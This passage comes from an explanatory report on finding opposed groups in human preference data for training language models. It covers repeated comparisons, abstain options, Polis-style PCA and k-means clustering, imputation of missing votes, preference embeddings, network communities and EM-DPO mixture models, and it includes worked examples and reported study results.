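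Other formats with more than two options also work, at least if the population consists of exactly two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) examines an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula in which people rank options by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. When there are four or more options overall, people's top three in order are enough, or their top two together with pairwise comparisons. Single choices from sets of two, three and four options are also enough, as are complete rankings of sets of four.

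Developers who prefer pairwise questions can instead ask each person many of them and keep that person's answers together. If p is the person's chance of choosing x over y, then log(p / (1 − p)) equals the difference between that person's scores for x and y. Each pair therefore gives one equation in the person's unknown weights, so finding three weights requires three suitably different pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues regard this as impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many features. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) adds that repeated comparisons from any single user may be hard to get, even on a platform with many comparisons overall, and that one user's answers may not help to predict another's.

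Detecting opposed camps takes much less data than measuring everyone's weights. In the filtering example, a user from either camp who compared strict filtering with no filtering twice would give the same answer both times about 96% of the time, while an indifferent user would do so 50% of the time. Two answers linked to each person could therefore be enough to detect a division that would not show up in any number of unlinked answers.

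### Two options against three in a simulation

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated users. They started with 990 short phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. Then they invented three personalities:

- Personality 1 likes openness and extraversion and dislikes neuroticism, with weights of 3, 2 and −2.5. It makes up 30% of users.
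- Personality 2 has exactly the opposite weights and also makes up 30%.
- Personality 3 makes up the remaining 40% and puts a weight of 2 on both conscientiousness and agreeableness.

Each simulated user chose once, from either two or three phrases. The researchers fed the choices to EM-DPO, their algorithm for estimating hidden types and training a language model for each. They matched each personality with the trained model that suited it best and checked how often that model preferred the phrase the user had chosen:

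| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models, true personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The single model's results were close to what the algebra predicts. Personalities 1 and 2 cancel out in pooled pairs, so the data look as if 40% of users had personality 3 and the rest had no preference. The model learned personality 3 fairly well and did little better than chance on the other two.

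Adding a third phrase raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 and 3.4 points for the opposed personalities but lowered it by 1.7 points for personality 3. On the other measure, how strongly the models favoured the chosen phrase, EM-DPO did better with three phrases than with two for all three personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues write that three-way data gave the best performance on both measures, which overstates the accuracy results.

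Even with three phrases, accuracy for the opposed personalities stayed far below the 76% to 77% that was possible when the researchers knew each respondent's personality. Some of the improvement may also have come from having more data, since the winner of a three-way choice beats two rivals. Accuracy didn't improve for personality 3, which has no opposite, and this suggests that extra data isn't the whole explanation. But the differences are small, and the researchers give no margins of error. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that three-way questions would find opposed groups among real people.

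### Telling a firm split from indecision

People given a third option still have to choose, so their answers don't reveal who would rather not choose. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota work out what anonymous forced choices can show about one pairwise question at a time, without assuming Bradley–Terry scores or weighted features.

Score a choice of output A as 1 and a choice of output B as −1. Each participant has an average answer, m, over all the times they might hypothetically answer the question. Someone who always picks A has an m of 1, and someone who picks A and B equally often has an m of 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

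- The direction of preference, μ, is the average of m across participants.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across participants. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same m, to 1, when half the participants always pick A and half always pick B.
- Hidden abstention, α, is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or "I can't compare these" if the form had allowed it.

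Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ, because the share of answers for A is (1 + μ)/2. An even split could come from people who all answer at random, from two equal camps whose members always give the same answer, or from people who have no preference but have to pick something. α can't exceed 1 − |μ|, and τ can't exceed 1 − α − μ². If 70% of answers favour A, then μ is 0.4, but α could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Collecting more answers improves the estimate of μ but doesn't narrow the ranges for α and τ.

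The right response depends on which of the three explanations is true. Random answers are safe to average, but two firm camps may need separate settings, and people who have no answer may need a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the explanations produce identical data, no analysis of anonymous forced choices can reliably pick the right response.

Their remedy is to ask some participants the same question twice. Suppose a participant picks A with probability p, so that m = 2p − 1. Two independent answers from this person differ if they pick A and then B or B and then A. The probability of this is

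2p(1 − p) = (1 − m²)/2

Let D_same be the average of this across participants:

D_same = (1 − average of m²)/2

Now take one answer from each of two participants chosen at random. Each answer is A with probability (1 + μ)/2 and B with probability (1 − μ)/2, so the answers differ with probability

D_diff = 2 × (1 + μ)/2 × (1 − μ)/2 = (1 − μ²)/2

Subtracting the first from the second gives

D_diff − D_same = (average of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2

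The last step holds because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the difference between how often different people disagree and how often people disagree with themselves.

Suppose different people disagree 50% of the time. If people contradict themselves 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. If they contradict themselves 50% of the time, τ is 0 and there is no evidence of opposed groups, even though the pooled answers are the same in both cases.

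Different populations can produce a τ of 0.8. One might have two equal camps whose members choose their own side about 95% of the time. Another might have 40% who always choose A, 40% who always choose B and 20% who answer at random. Both have a self-disagreement rate of 10%. A high τ also doesn't prove that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that participants might consistently interpret the task differently or apply different standards.

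The method assumes that only a person's stable preference links their two answers. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more decided than they are. If participants all answered at random and then repeated their answers, τ would be 1. Leaving time between the questions should help, though genuine changes of mind in the interval would make τ too low. If each participant sees the outputs in the same order both times, a habit of clicking on the left will also look like a firm preference, so developers should randomize the order each time.

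Repeating a question doesn't reveal hidden abstention, because a person who has no preference and a person who wavers both give random answers. Detecting it requires an abstain option. Without one, forced answers may even misrepresent which reply people prefer. Suppose 30% of participants prefer the long reply, 30% prefer the short one and 40% have no preference but pick the short reply to save time. The short reply wins 70% to 30%, although the people who care are evenly divided.

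Participants may need separate buttons for "both are equally good" and "I can't compare these". Someone who finds two policies equally good loses nothing whichever is chosen, but someone who can't compare them may have strong and conflicting reasons. People also differ in how readily they declare ties. In the aesthetic judgements reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from 0% for one expert to 25.7% for another. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, perhaps because ties hid real differences in quality.

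Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. In the main test they generated 360 questions of three kinds: those with mostly random answers, those with strong persistent disagreement, and those with many hidden abstentions. All three kinds had the same distribution of pooled results, so pooled answers alone identified a question's kind no better than chance. Repeating questions identified persistent disagreement but couldn't separate abstention from random answering, and adding an abstain option identified only abstention. Only the two together reliably distinguished all three kinds.

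The computer generated these answers from the assumptions in the proofs, including that repeat answers are independent, so the test checks the formulas, not how people behave. It does suggest that adding a modest number of repeats to a larger survey can be enough. If τ is 0.8 and the overall split is even and already well measured, asking 100 people twice would estimate τ with a standard error of about 0.06. Developers who want a guarantee across many questions, some of them close to a cut-off, would need to ask far more people twice.

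### What a dataset needs

Like the column totals in the earlier table of four participants, a high τ on each of two questions doesn't show whether the same people are on the same side both times. To find groups and check that they are real, a dataset needs all of the following:

- **Participant identifiers**, so that analysts can see which answers came from the same person.
- **Shared items**, so that they can compare different people's answers to the same question.
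- **Repeats**, so that they can separate firm disagreement from wavering.
- **An abstain option**, preferably with separate buttons for a tie and for "can't compare".

The major public preference datasets fall short on the first two because their labels are single or merged. Xu and colleagues add that since 2022 developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are, so outsiders can't check the private datasets either. Even individual scores, like those now in HelpSteer2, can reveal groups only if each annotator keeps the same identifier across examples.

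Newer studies meet some of the requirements. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues had shared items, but any two participants had fewer than two prompts in common on average. That overlap is enough to study consensus on a prompt but far too small to sort people into groups. The aesthetic judgements in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* come closer, since the researchers could compare the experts' rankings and count the ties in each. Repeats are probably the hardest requirement to meet, because they cost as much as new answers and seem to add nothing to the size of the dataset.

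Linking answers to people also puts their privacy at risk. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million patterns of answers, so a participant's row can be unique even without a name on it. Someone who knows a few of a colleague's opinions might find the row and read the rest. The risk is greatest for the questions most likely to reveal conflict, such as those about religion, politics or welfare claims. It grows if the dataset includes the annotators' backgrounds, which Xu and colleagues recommend collecting to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

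Developers can reduce the risk without giving up the analysis. They can replace names with random codes, and if they repeat questions within one session, they don't need to recognise the participant later. Saravanan and colleagues envisage asking most people once, anonymously, and collecting repeats from a smaller subset, which limits the expense and the number of people whose answers must be linked. Developers can also keep the linked answers private and publish only the rates of disagreement for each question. Outsiders could then see how much of the disagreement persists, but they would have to trust the developers' account of who disagrees with whom.

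## Grouping people by their votes

Developers can look for groups once a dataset records who gave which answer and enough people have answered the same questions. The best-documented way to do this at scale comes from Polis, the platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the Netherlands have used Polis for public consultations, and Anthropic used it to gather principles for a language model.

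### From votes to a map

Suppose the chatbot company asks six people to agree (+) or disagree (−) with four statements about filtering:

| Participant | A. Filter violent content for everyone | B. Better to block a few harmless requests than miss a harmful one | C. Adults should be able to turn the filter off | D. Explain every refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + |
| 2 | + | + | − | − |
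| 3 | + | + | − | + |
| 4 | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | + | + |

Participants 1 to 3 want a strict filter and participants 4 to 6 don't. Two of the three people in each group agree with statement D, so it doesn't separate the groups.

Polis turns these answers into a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). If a participant hasn't seen a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of other people's votes on it. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, because people whose rows are mostly averages would pile up in the middle of the map.

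A real matrix may have more than 100 columns, so Polis reduces each row to two numbers using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA first subtracts each column's average from its entries. The columns for statements A, B and C average 0, so they don't change. D's column averages 1/3, so agreeing with D becomes 2/3 and disagreeing becomes −4/3.

PCA then gives each statement a weight and adds up each person's weighted votes. It chooses the weights (whose squares must add up to 1) that spread people's totals out as much as possible. Here the best weights are 1/√3 for A and B, −1/√3 for C and 0 for D, because each person's votes on A and B match and their vote on C is the opposite. Participants 1 to 3 each get (1 + 1 + 1)/√3, or 1.73, and participants 4 to 6 get −1.73. The second number comes from the weights that capture the most remaining spread, which here fall entirely on D.

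| Participants | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −1.33 |
| 4 and 6 | −1.73 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −1.73 | −1.33 |

The first coordinate accounts for 77% of the variation in the votes and the second for the other 23%. Two coordinates capture all the variation only because three of the four statements divide people the same way.

### From the map to groups

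Polis then groups people who are close together on the map, using k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. With k set to 2 and centres starting at participants 1 and 4, the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The centres move to (1.73, 0) and (−1.73, 0), and the algorithm stops. (In a large conversation, Polis first forms 100 small clusters and then groups those, mainly so that it can update the picture quickly.)

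A different starting point can change the answer. If the centres start at participants 1 and 2, participants 4 and 6 are closer to participant 1 (3.46 against 4) and participant 5 is closer to participant 2. The centres move to (0, 0.67) and (0, −1.33), nobody changes group, and the algorithm stops at {1, 3, 4, 6} and {2, 5}. These groups divide people by whether they want refusals explained, and mix the two camps on filtering. They fit the data much worse, since the squared distances from the centres add up to 18 instead of 5.3.

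Analysts usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the best fit. Polis Community's *API Reference*, which documents a Python version of the pipeline, describes a Polis-style rule that starts from the first distinct points in the data. That rule would produce the worse grouping if applied directly to these six people.

The next problem is choosing k. Polis uses the silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group. For each person, let a be the average distance to the other members of their group and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The person's score is

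s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the person fits their group well, and a negative score suggests they belong in another one. A person alone in a group scores 0. With the two filtering camps as the groups, participant 1 has a = 1 and b = 3.64, which gives a score of 0.73. Participant 2 disagrees with both allies about D and scores only 0.48.

The average score is 0.643 for two groups, 0.641 for three and 0.667 for four. Four groups narrowly win because participants 1 and 3 gave identical answers, as did 4 and 6. Polis would still report two. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found that its code limits k to 2 plus one for every twelve points on the map, up to a maximum of five. Six people can therefore form only two groups. (They would count despite having fewer than seven votes each, because Polis makes an exception for people who have voted on every statement.)

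The four-group answer isn't necessarily more useful to the company. If the company could explain refusals only to people who want explanations, the split over D would cause little regret. The silhouette measures how compact and well separated the groups are on the map, so it would be the same even if nobody cared much about filtering.

To help people interpret the groups, Polis finds statements that distinguish each group from the rest. It estimates the chance that a group member agrees with a statement as (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes), then divides this by the same estimate for everyone else. All three members of the strict camp agree with A, which gives 4/5. Nobody in the other camp does, which gives 1/5, so the ratio is 4. The ratio for D is 1. Polis multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence and shows the statements that score highest. It uses a separate score to find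 statements that all the groups support.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, part of the platform's documentation, acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to find groups. It describes k-means as predictable and easy to interpret but very limited in the patterns it can find.

### A consultation about Uber

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in 2015, in a Taiwanese consultation on whether Uber could operate legally. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

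Polis found two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The first coordinate captured 22% of the variation in votes and mostly reflected this division. The second captured 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation in general. Most people supported regulation, so their votes varied less on it.

Small and colleagues also found that wording affected how divided the groups looked. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, yet both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. If organisers had asked only about taxi drivers' manners and whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, the two sides would have seemed further apart. The example supports using participants' own statements, but it comes from the platform's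 developers, who didn't compare their method with another way of grouping the same votes.

### How much the software decides

Gelauff examined how much the number of groups found in a Polis conversation depends on the platform. People who write about these conversations often lead with that number and treat it as a finding about the public. He searched online for published Polis data and collected 271 conversations. He excluded those with fewer than 100 voters, no clear voting period or doubtful votes, which left 119. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements.

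He reran the grouping from scratch on the final vote matrix from each conversation, with the same limits on k. This was possible for 112 conversations.

| Calculation | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

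The reported and recomputed numbers of groups matched in 70 of the 112 conversations (62.5%). The new calculation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Two groups is such a common result that about half the conversations would match even if the two numbers were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is only about 0.25.

Two groupings can also have the same number of groups but put different people together. Gelauff tried to reproduce the exported groups and could not recover them "in any meaningful way". He claims only that his recomputed numbers are different, not that they are more correct, and deciding which are better would require a closer look at each conversation.

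The mismatch arises because Polis updates its results while people are still voting, and each calculation starts with the previous one's map axes, group centres and the count that decides when k can change. A new k has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, which stops the number of groups on the screen from changing back and forth. In the six-person example, participants 1 and 2 differ only on D, so if they arrive first, k-means may put one centre on each. When the others arrive, a calculation that starts from those centres can keep dividing people by their votes on D, while a fresh one could find the division over filtering.

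The exported data contain only the final state, so outsiders can't retrace these steps. Randomness is a much smaller problem. When Gelauff changed the random starting point of the first PCA calculation, the results were identical in 97.8% of cases.

Recomputing the groups can't correct for the other influences he describes, because they affect which votes exist in the first place. One is routing, the rule that decides which statement a participant sees next. Let S be the number of votes on a statement, and let a and p be the shares that are agreements and passes, adjusted so that a new statement starts with both at 1/2. E is the statement's extremity, which is higher if it separates people on the map. The chance of showing the statement is proportional to

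[(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

The last factor gives new statements a boost that fades as votes come in. The factor a favours statements that people agree with. If two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, one that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects. A bigger concern for developers looking for conflict is a statement that matters to a minority. With 20 votes, a statement that two people support has about a fortieth of the priority of one that 18 people support. The extremity factor could offset part of this, but a small group's demands may still get too few votes to affect the map.

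The rule has also changed over time. Polis gave every statement the same chance of being shown until January 2018, and a bug had a similar effect from March 2025 to July 2026. The same participants and statements could therefore have produced different vote matrices in different years.

The organisers also have a large influence on the groups. They typically wrote 23 statements before anyone voted, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. Disagreements made up 29.4% of votes on the opening statements but 17.0% on participants' statements, so the organisers' statements probably affected the groups more than an equal number of participants' statements did.

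Repeating a statement can change the groups even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose the company adds three paraphrases of D to the six-person example and everyone votes on them as they voted on D. Four statements now measure attitudes to explanations and three measure attitudes to filtering. The best division into two groups becomes {1, 3, 4, 6} and {2, 5}. Duplicates are a problem on Polis, where Small and colleagues note that participants become more likely to submit them as a conversation grows.

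Moderators then decide which statements stay. They rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, and Polis sets the votes on rejected statements to zero before it groups people. Rejected statements drew more passes than other statements in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. A company consulting people about its own product would have a stronger motive to remove statements it finds inconvenient.

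Gelauff's study is observational, and several of the conversations had the same organisers, so it can't show how much each choice changed the groups. He advises organisers to clean the data and run their own analysis after voting ends. An AI developer can easily follow this advice, because setting an objective doesn't require a live map. The developer can merge duplicates, try several starting points and check whether the same people still end up in the same group.

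### Filling in missing votes

In about half of the conversations that Gelauff classified, participants typically voted on most of the available statements. In the rest, the median participant voted on 15% of them. Only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session, so people who voted early rarely saw statements that others added later. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which can therefore make up most of a large vote matrix.

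These averages pull people towards the middle. Suppose a newcomer to the six-person conversation agrees with A and D and doesn't see B or C. On the existing map, the two missing votes count as 0, which puts the newcomer at (0.58, 0.67). Someone who shared all of participant 1's views would be at (1.73, 0.67). To correct for this pull, Polis multiplies both coordinates by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number the person voted on. Here that is √(4/2), or about 1.41, which moves the newcomer to (0.82, 0.94). If the newcomer does share participant 1's views, the first coordinate is still less than half of what it should be, and the second is now too large.

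If every statement has the same weight and a person votes consistently, voting on a quarter of the statements places them halfway to their true position. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc" and point out that routing breaks its assumptions by showing the most informative statements first. They also found a bug that counted rejected statements as votes, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

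*Phenomenon that Polis with the most votes are lumped together*, an informal note by nishio, describes data with three distinct clusters. Filling in missing votes with averages created points between the clusters, which then no longer separated clearly. To avoid this, nishio suggests copying missing votes from people who gave the same answers elsewhere. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) applies such a method, k-nearest neighbours, to survey data. This method would work well for the newcomer, whose two votes match those of participants 1 and 3. Copying those participants' other votes would put the newcomer at exactly (1.73, 0.67).

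But the copying assumes that people who agree on a few things agree on the rest. If the newcomer thinks adults should be able to turn the filter off, the method has recorded the opposite view for them and made the strict camp look more united than it is. Filling from neighbours can exaggerate groups in this way, while filling with averages tends to hide them, so a group that appears under both is more believable than one that appears under only one. *Matrix factorisation*, which *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) applies to Polis data, also risks exaggerating groups. It describes each person and each statement with a few numbers, fits these to the recorded votes and uses them to predict the missing ones.

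Other methods treat missing votes as information. *Contrastive Multiple Correspondence Analysis (cMCA)* (2020) treats a missing answer as its own category. That makes sense in a survey, where people may skip a question for a reason, but on Polis a missing vote often means that the software never showed the person the statement, so this approach might group people by when they arrived. *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) estimates how likely each person is to vote and whether they vote more often when they support a proposal. In records from the French National Assembly, where 85% of votes were missing, one group of opposition members tended to turn up when they supported a proposal, so an average of other people's votes would be a poor guess at their missing ones.

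Polis can also record a missing vote the same way as a pass. It fills in missing votes with the statement's average, which is 0 when the statement divides people evenly, and 0 is also the code for a pass. A person who never saw the statement then looks the same as one who considered it and couldn't decide.

### What PCA does to yes-or-no answers

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *PCA*, participants are closer together on the map if they tend to agree. This holds only to the extent that the map's two coordinates capture the variation in votes. In the Uber conversation they captured about 28%, so two people could be close together on the map and still disagree about many statements.

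PCA also gives more influence to statements that split people evenly. If a share q of participants disagrees with a statement and the rest agree, the variance of the votes is 4q(1 − q). This is 1 for an even split but only 0.19 if 5% disagree. Suppose 5% of participants reject ten statements that everyone else accepts. Those ten statements contribute a total variance of 1.9, less than the 2 contributed by two evenly split statements on which each person votes the same way. A small group can therefore differ sharply from everyone else and barely show up on the map. Regret doesn't shrink with the size of the group, so this is a serious weakness in a method for detecting conflict.

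Yes-or-no answers cause another distortion. In a hypothetical survey, 90% of people want the chatbot to filter the most extreme content, and 10% want it to filter all violent content. Everyone in the 10% is also in the 90%, so the answers fit a single scale from lenient to strict. Yet the correlation between the two statements is only 0.11, because so many people accept the first and reject the second. PCA would treat the statements as nearly unrelated and might place them on different axes.

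*An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017), a set of lecture notes, expresses doubt about using PCA on votes with so few options. It proposes checking whether the results are similar when people answer on a scale of intensity. Developers could do this with a subset of participants, although differences in how people use rating scales would affect the comparison.

Analysts can also group voters without PCA. *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026) studies online organisations whose members vote on proposals. It measures how differently each pair of members votes, draws a two-dimensional map that preserves those differences as well as possible, then applies k-means and the silhouette score. For one proposal, this produced two groups that overlapped with a division already visible in the members' actions. Because the map has only two dimensions, this method can lose disagreements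 just as PCA can.

*Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) groups people directly from their answers, without a map. It analyses 16 votes by 434 members of the US House of Representatives and estimates the probability that each pair of members belongs in the same group. The main groups it finds are subdivisions of the two parties. These probabilities show which people the method can't place with confidence, whereas k-means assigns everyone to a group, including people halfway between two centres.

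### Similar words and opposite views

Polis does not use the text of the statements. Developers who collect open answers may not have a vote matrix, but they can compare the texts instead. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and software measures how similar two lists are. However, these models mostly learn to match texts about the same subject. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe distinguish this semantic similarity from preferential similarity, which is high when a person who endorses one text would also endorse the other.

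*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* gives the example of a text saying that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A standard model rated it more similar to a text that took the opposite position in almost the same words (0.87) than to one that expressed the same view in different words (0.82). If a developer grouped people by these scores, the two opponents would be more likely to end up together than the two allies.

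Blair and colleagues tested how often embeddings get preferences right, using 11 datasets from online consultations and surveys with 1,462 participants. Each test compared a participant's text with two other statements, one of which the participant had rated higher. The embedding model was correct if it placed the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text. Random guessing would be correct half the time. The researchers then had a language model write 875 harder tests, in which the statement with similar wording took the opposite position.

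| Embedding model | Correct on participants' real ratings | Correct on the harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The models did better than chance on real ratings, probably because people who share a view often share a vocabulary. When the opponent's statement had the more similar wording, three of the models usually chose it. The researchers designed these tests to be difficult, so the low scores don't predict how often embeddings would fail in practice. But some opposing statements do have nearly identical wording, such as "Adults should be able to turn the filter off" and "Adults should not be able to turn the filter off."

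Training on similar examples raised Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy to 80.0% on the harder tests and 68.6% on real ratings. It helped some other models much less, and BGE-large still reached only 32.8% on the harder tests. Combining text with votes worked best. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn which combinations of the numbers it outputs predicted preferences. This raised accuracy to 81.1% on the harder tests and 77.6% on real ratings. About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to match the retrained model.

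Even a few votes can therefore correct much of the confusion about wording. But the tests measured whether a model ranks statements correctly for one person, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the distances between people are accurate enough for grouping. The researchers also advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

### Grouping people through a network

Network methods link people who gave similar answers and look for communities, which are sets of people with many links among themselves and few to outsiders. They don't need a two-dimensional map, and the communities don't have to form compact clusters around a centre. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, rescale every answer to run from −1 to 1. For two people who have answered n questions, they calculate

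similarity = n − the sum of the differences between their answers

Two people with identical answers score n, and two people at opposite ends of every scale score −n. The researchers link every pair that scores above a threshold, then lower the threshold until at least 80% of people are connected, directly or through others.

The Girvan–Newman algorithm splits the network into communities. It finds the link that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between pairs of people, removes it, recalculates the paths and repeats until the network separates into disconnected groups. Links between two communities tend to lie on many shortest paths because everyone in one community has to use them to reach the other.

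The six-person example shows a weakness in the threshold rule. Participants 1 and 2 disagree on one statement and have a similarity of 2, while participants 1 and 4 disagree on three and have a similarity of −2. With a threshold just below 2, the network already consists of the two filtering camps. But each camp contains only half the people, so the rule keeps lowering the threshold until it links people who disagree on three out of four statements. The method works better when some people fall between the camps than when the two camps are cleanly separated.

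The researchers applied the algorithm to eight political questions from the 2016 American National Election Study. Of the 3,081 people who had answered all eight, 2,714 were in the connected network. The algorithm first split off only 41 people, so the researchers ran it again on the rest. It then removed 190 of the network's roughly 50,000 links and produced communities of 1,818 and 855 people, which corresponded mostly to Democrats and Republicans. This is reassuring because the algorithm had no information about party.

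Dinkelberg and colleagues also used a survey of attitudes to science and health in more than 140 countries, and found two large communities in five of the countries. They checked these communities by grouping the same people with hierarchical clustering. The two methods put 98.5% of people in matching groups in Singapore, more than 92% in Congo and Nicaragua, 85% in Venezuela, and 54% in Cameroon. Given the sizes of the groups in Cameroon, two unrelated groupings would match for about 59% of people. Dinkelberg and colleagues conclude that their methods are consistent with one another, but the Cameroon result contradicts this.

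The election analysis excluded people with incomplete answers. Doing the same in a typical open-ended Polis conversation would remove almost everyone. Developers could instead compare each pair of people on the statements both voted on, but if there are few such statements, a single answer could create or remove a link. A network is therefore most useful for a fixed questionnaire that everyone completes, where it can serve as a check on k-means.

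## Estimating hidden types from comparisons

K-means and network methods compare people's answers to the same statements. Comparison data for language models rarely allow this, because annotators usually judge different pairs of outputs. A mixture model can still group these annotators by treating each one as a member of one of K latent types, each with its own reward function. Because a reward function predicts a choice between any two outputs, the model can assign two people to the same type even if they never judged the same pair.

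Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type or what each type wants. If developers knew each person's type, they could fit a reward model for each type in the usual way, and if they knew the reward models, they could work out which one best explained each person's answers. Expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm from the 1970s, starts with a guess and alternates between solving these two problems.

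### One round of the algorithm

Suppose the chatbot company shows people pairs of replies, one stricter than the other. It guesses that types A and B are equally common, and that type A chooses the stricter reply with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. One participant chooses the stricter reply in three comparisons out of four. The probability of those four answers is

- 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 for type A
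- 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189 for type B

Since the types are equally common, the participant belongs to type A with probability 0.1024 / (0.1024 + 0.0189), or about 0.84. This is the expectation step. Here are the results for five participants who each made four comparisons:

| Stricter replies chosen | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of type A | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

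The maximisation step refits each type, using these probabilities as weights. The participant who chose three stricter replies counts as 0.84 of a person in type A and 0.16 of a person in type B. The five participants' probabilities of being type A add up to 2.26, so type A's estimated share of the population falls from 50% to 45%. The weighted total of type A's choices is 9.03, of which 7.25 were for the stricter reply, so its estimated probability of choosing the stricter reply stays at about 0.80. Type B's falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

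The company then repeats both steps with the new numbers. The participant who chose three stricter replies now belongs to type A with probability 0.88. The algorithm stops when the numbers barely change from one round to the next.

### Training a language model for each type

In practice each type needs a whole reward function, or even its own language model. EM-DPO, the algorithm behind the earlier personality experiment, takes the second approach. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did:

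score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how far the trained model can drift from the starting one. Chidambaram and colleagues combine this with EM as follows:

1. Make K copies of the starting model and give each type a share of 1/K.
2. For each participant and each type, multiply the type's share by the probabilities that its model gives to all of that participant's choices. Divide by the total for all types to get the probability that the participant belongs to the type.
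3. Set each type's share to the average of its probabilities across participants.
4. Retrain each type's model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that the participant belongs to that type.
5. Return to step 2. The researchers used five rounds.

In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues gave each simulated user 32 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polling data on subjects such as politics and religion. They simulated 1,500 users for training: 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user picked answers at random in the proportions found in their country's polls. For example, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, so each simulated Mexican supported it with probability 0.84. The researchers then chose the rejected answer at random from the other options.

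EM-DPO had no access to the users' countries. As in the personality experiment, the researchers measured the accuracy of the model that suited each group best, this time with 400 new users:

| Training method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| K-means groups, one model each | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
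| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO did better than the single model for Britain and Pakistan and worse for Indonesia and Mexico. Its accuracy averaged 73.5% over the four countries, against 73.0% for the single model. The models trained with known countries averaged only 74.0%, so separating these users could improve accuracy only slightly.

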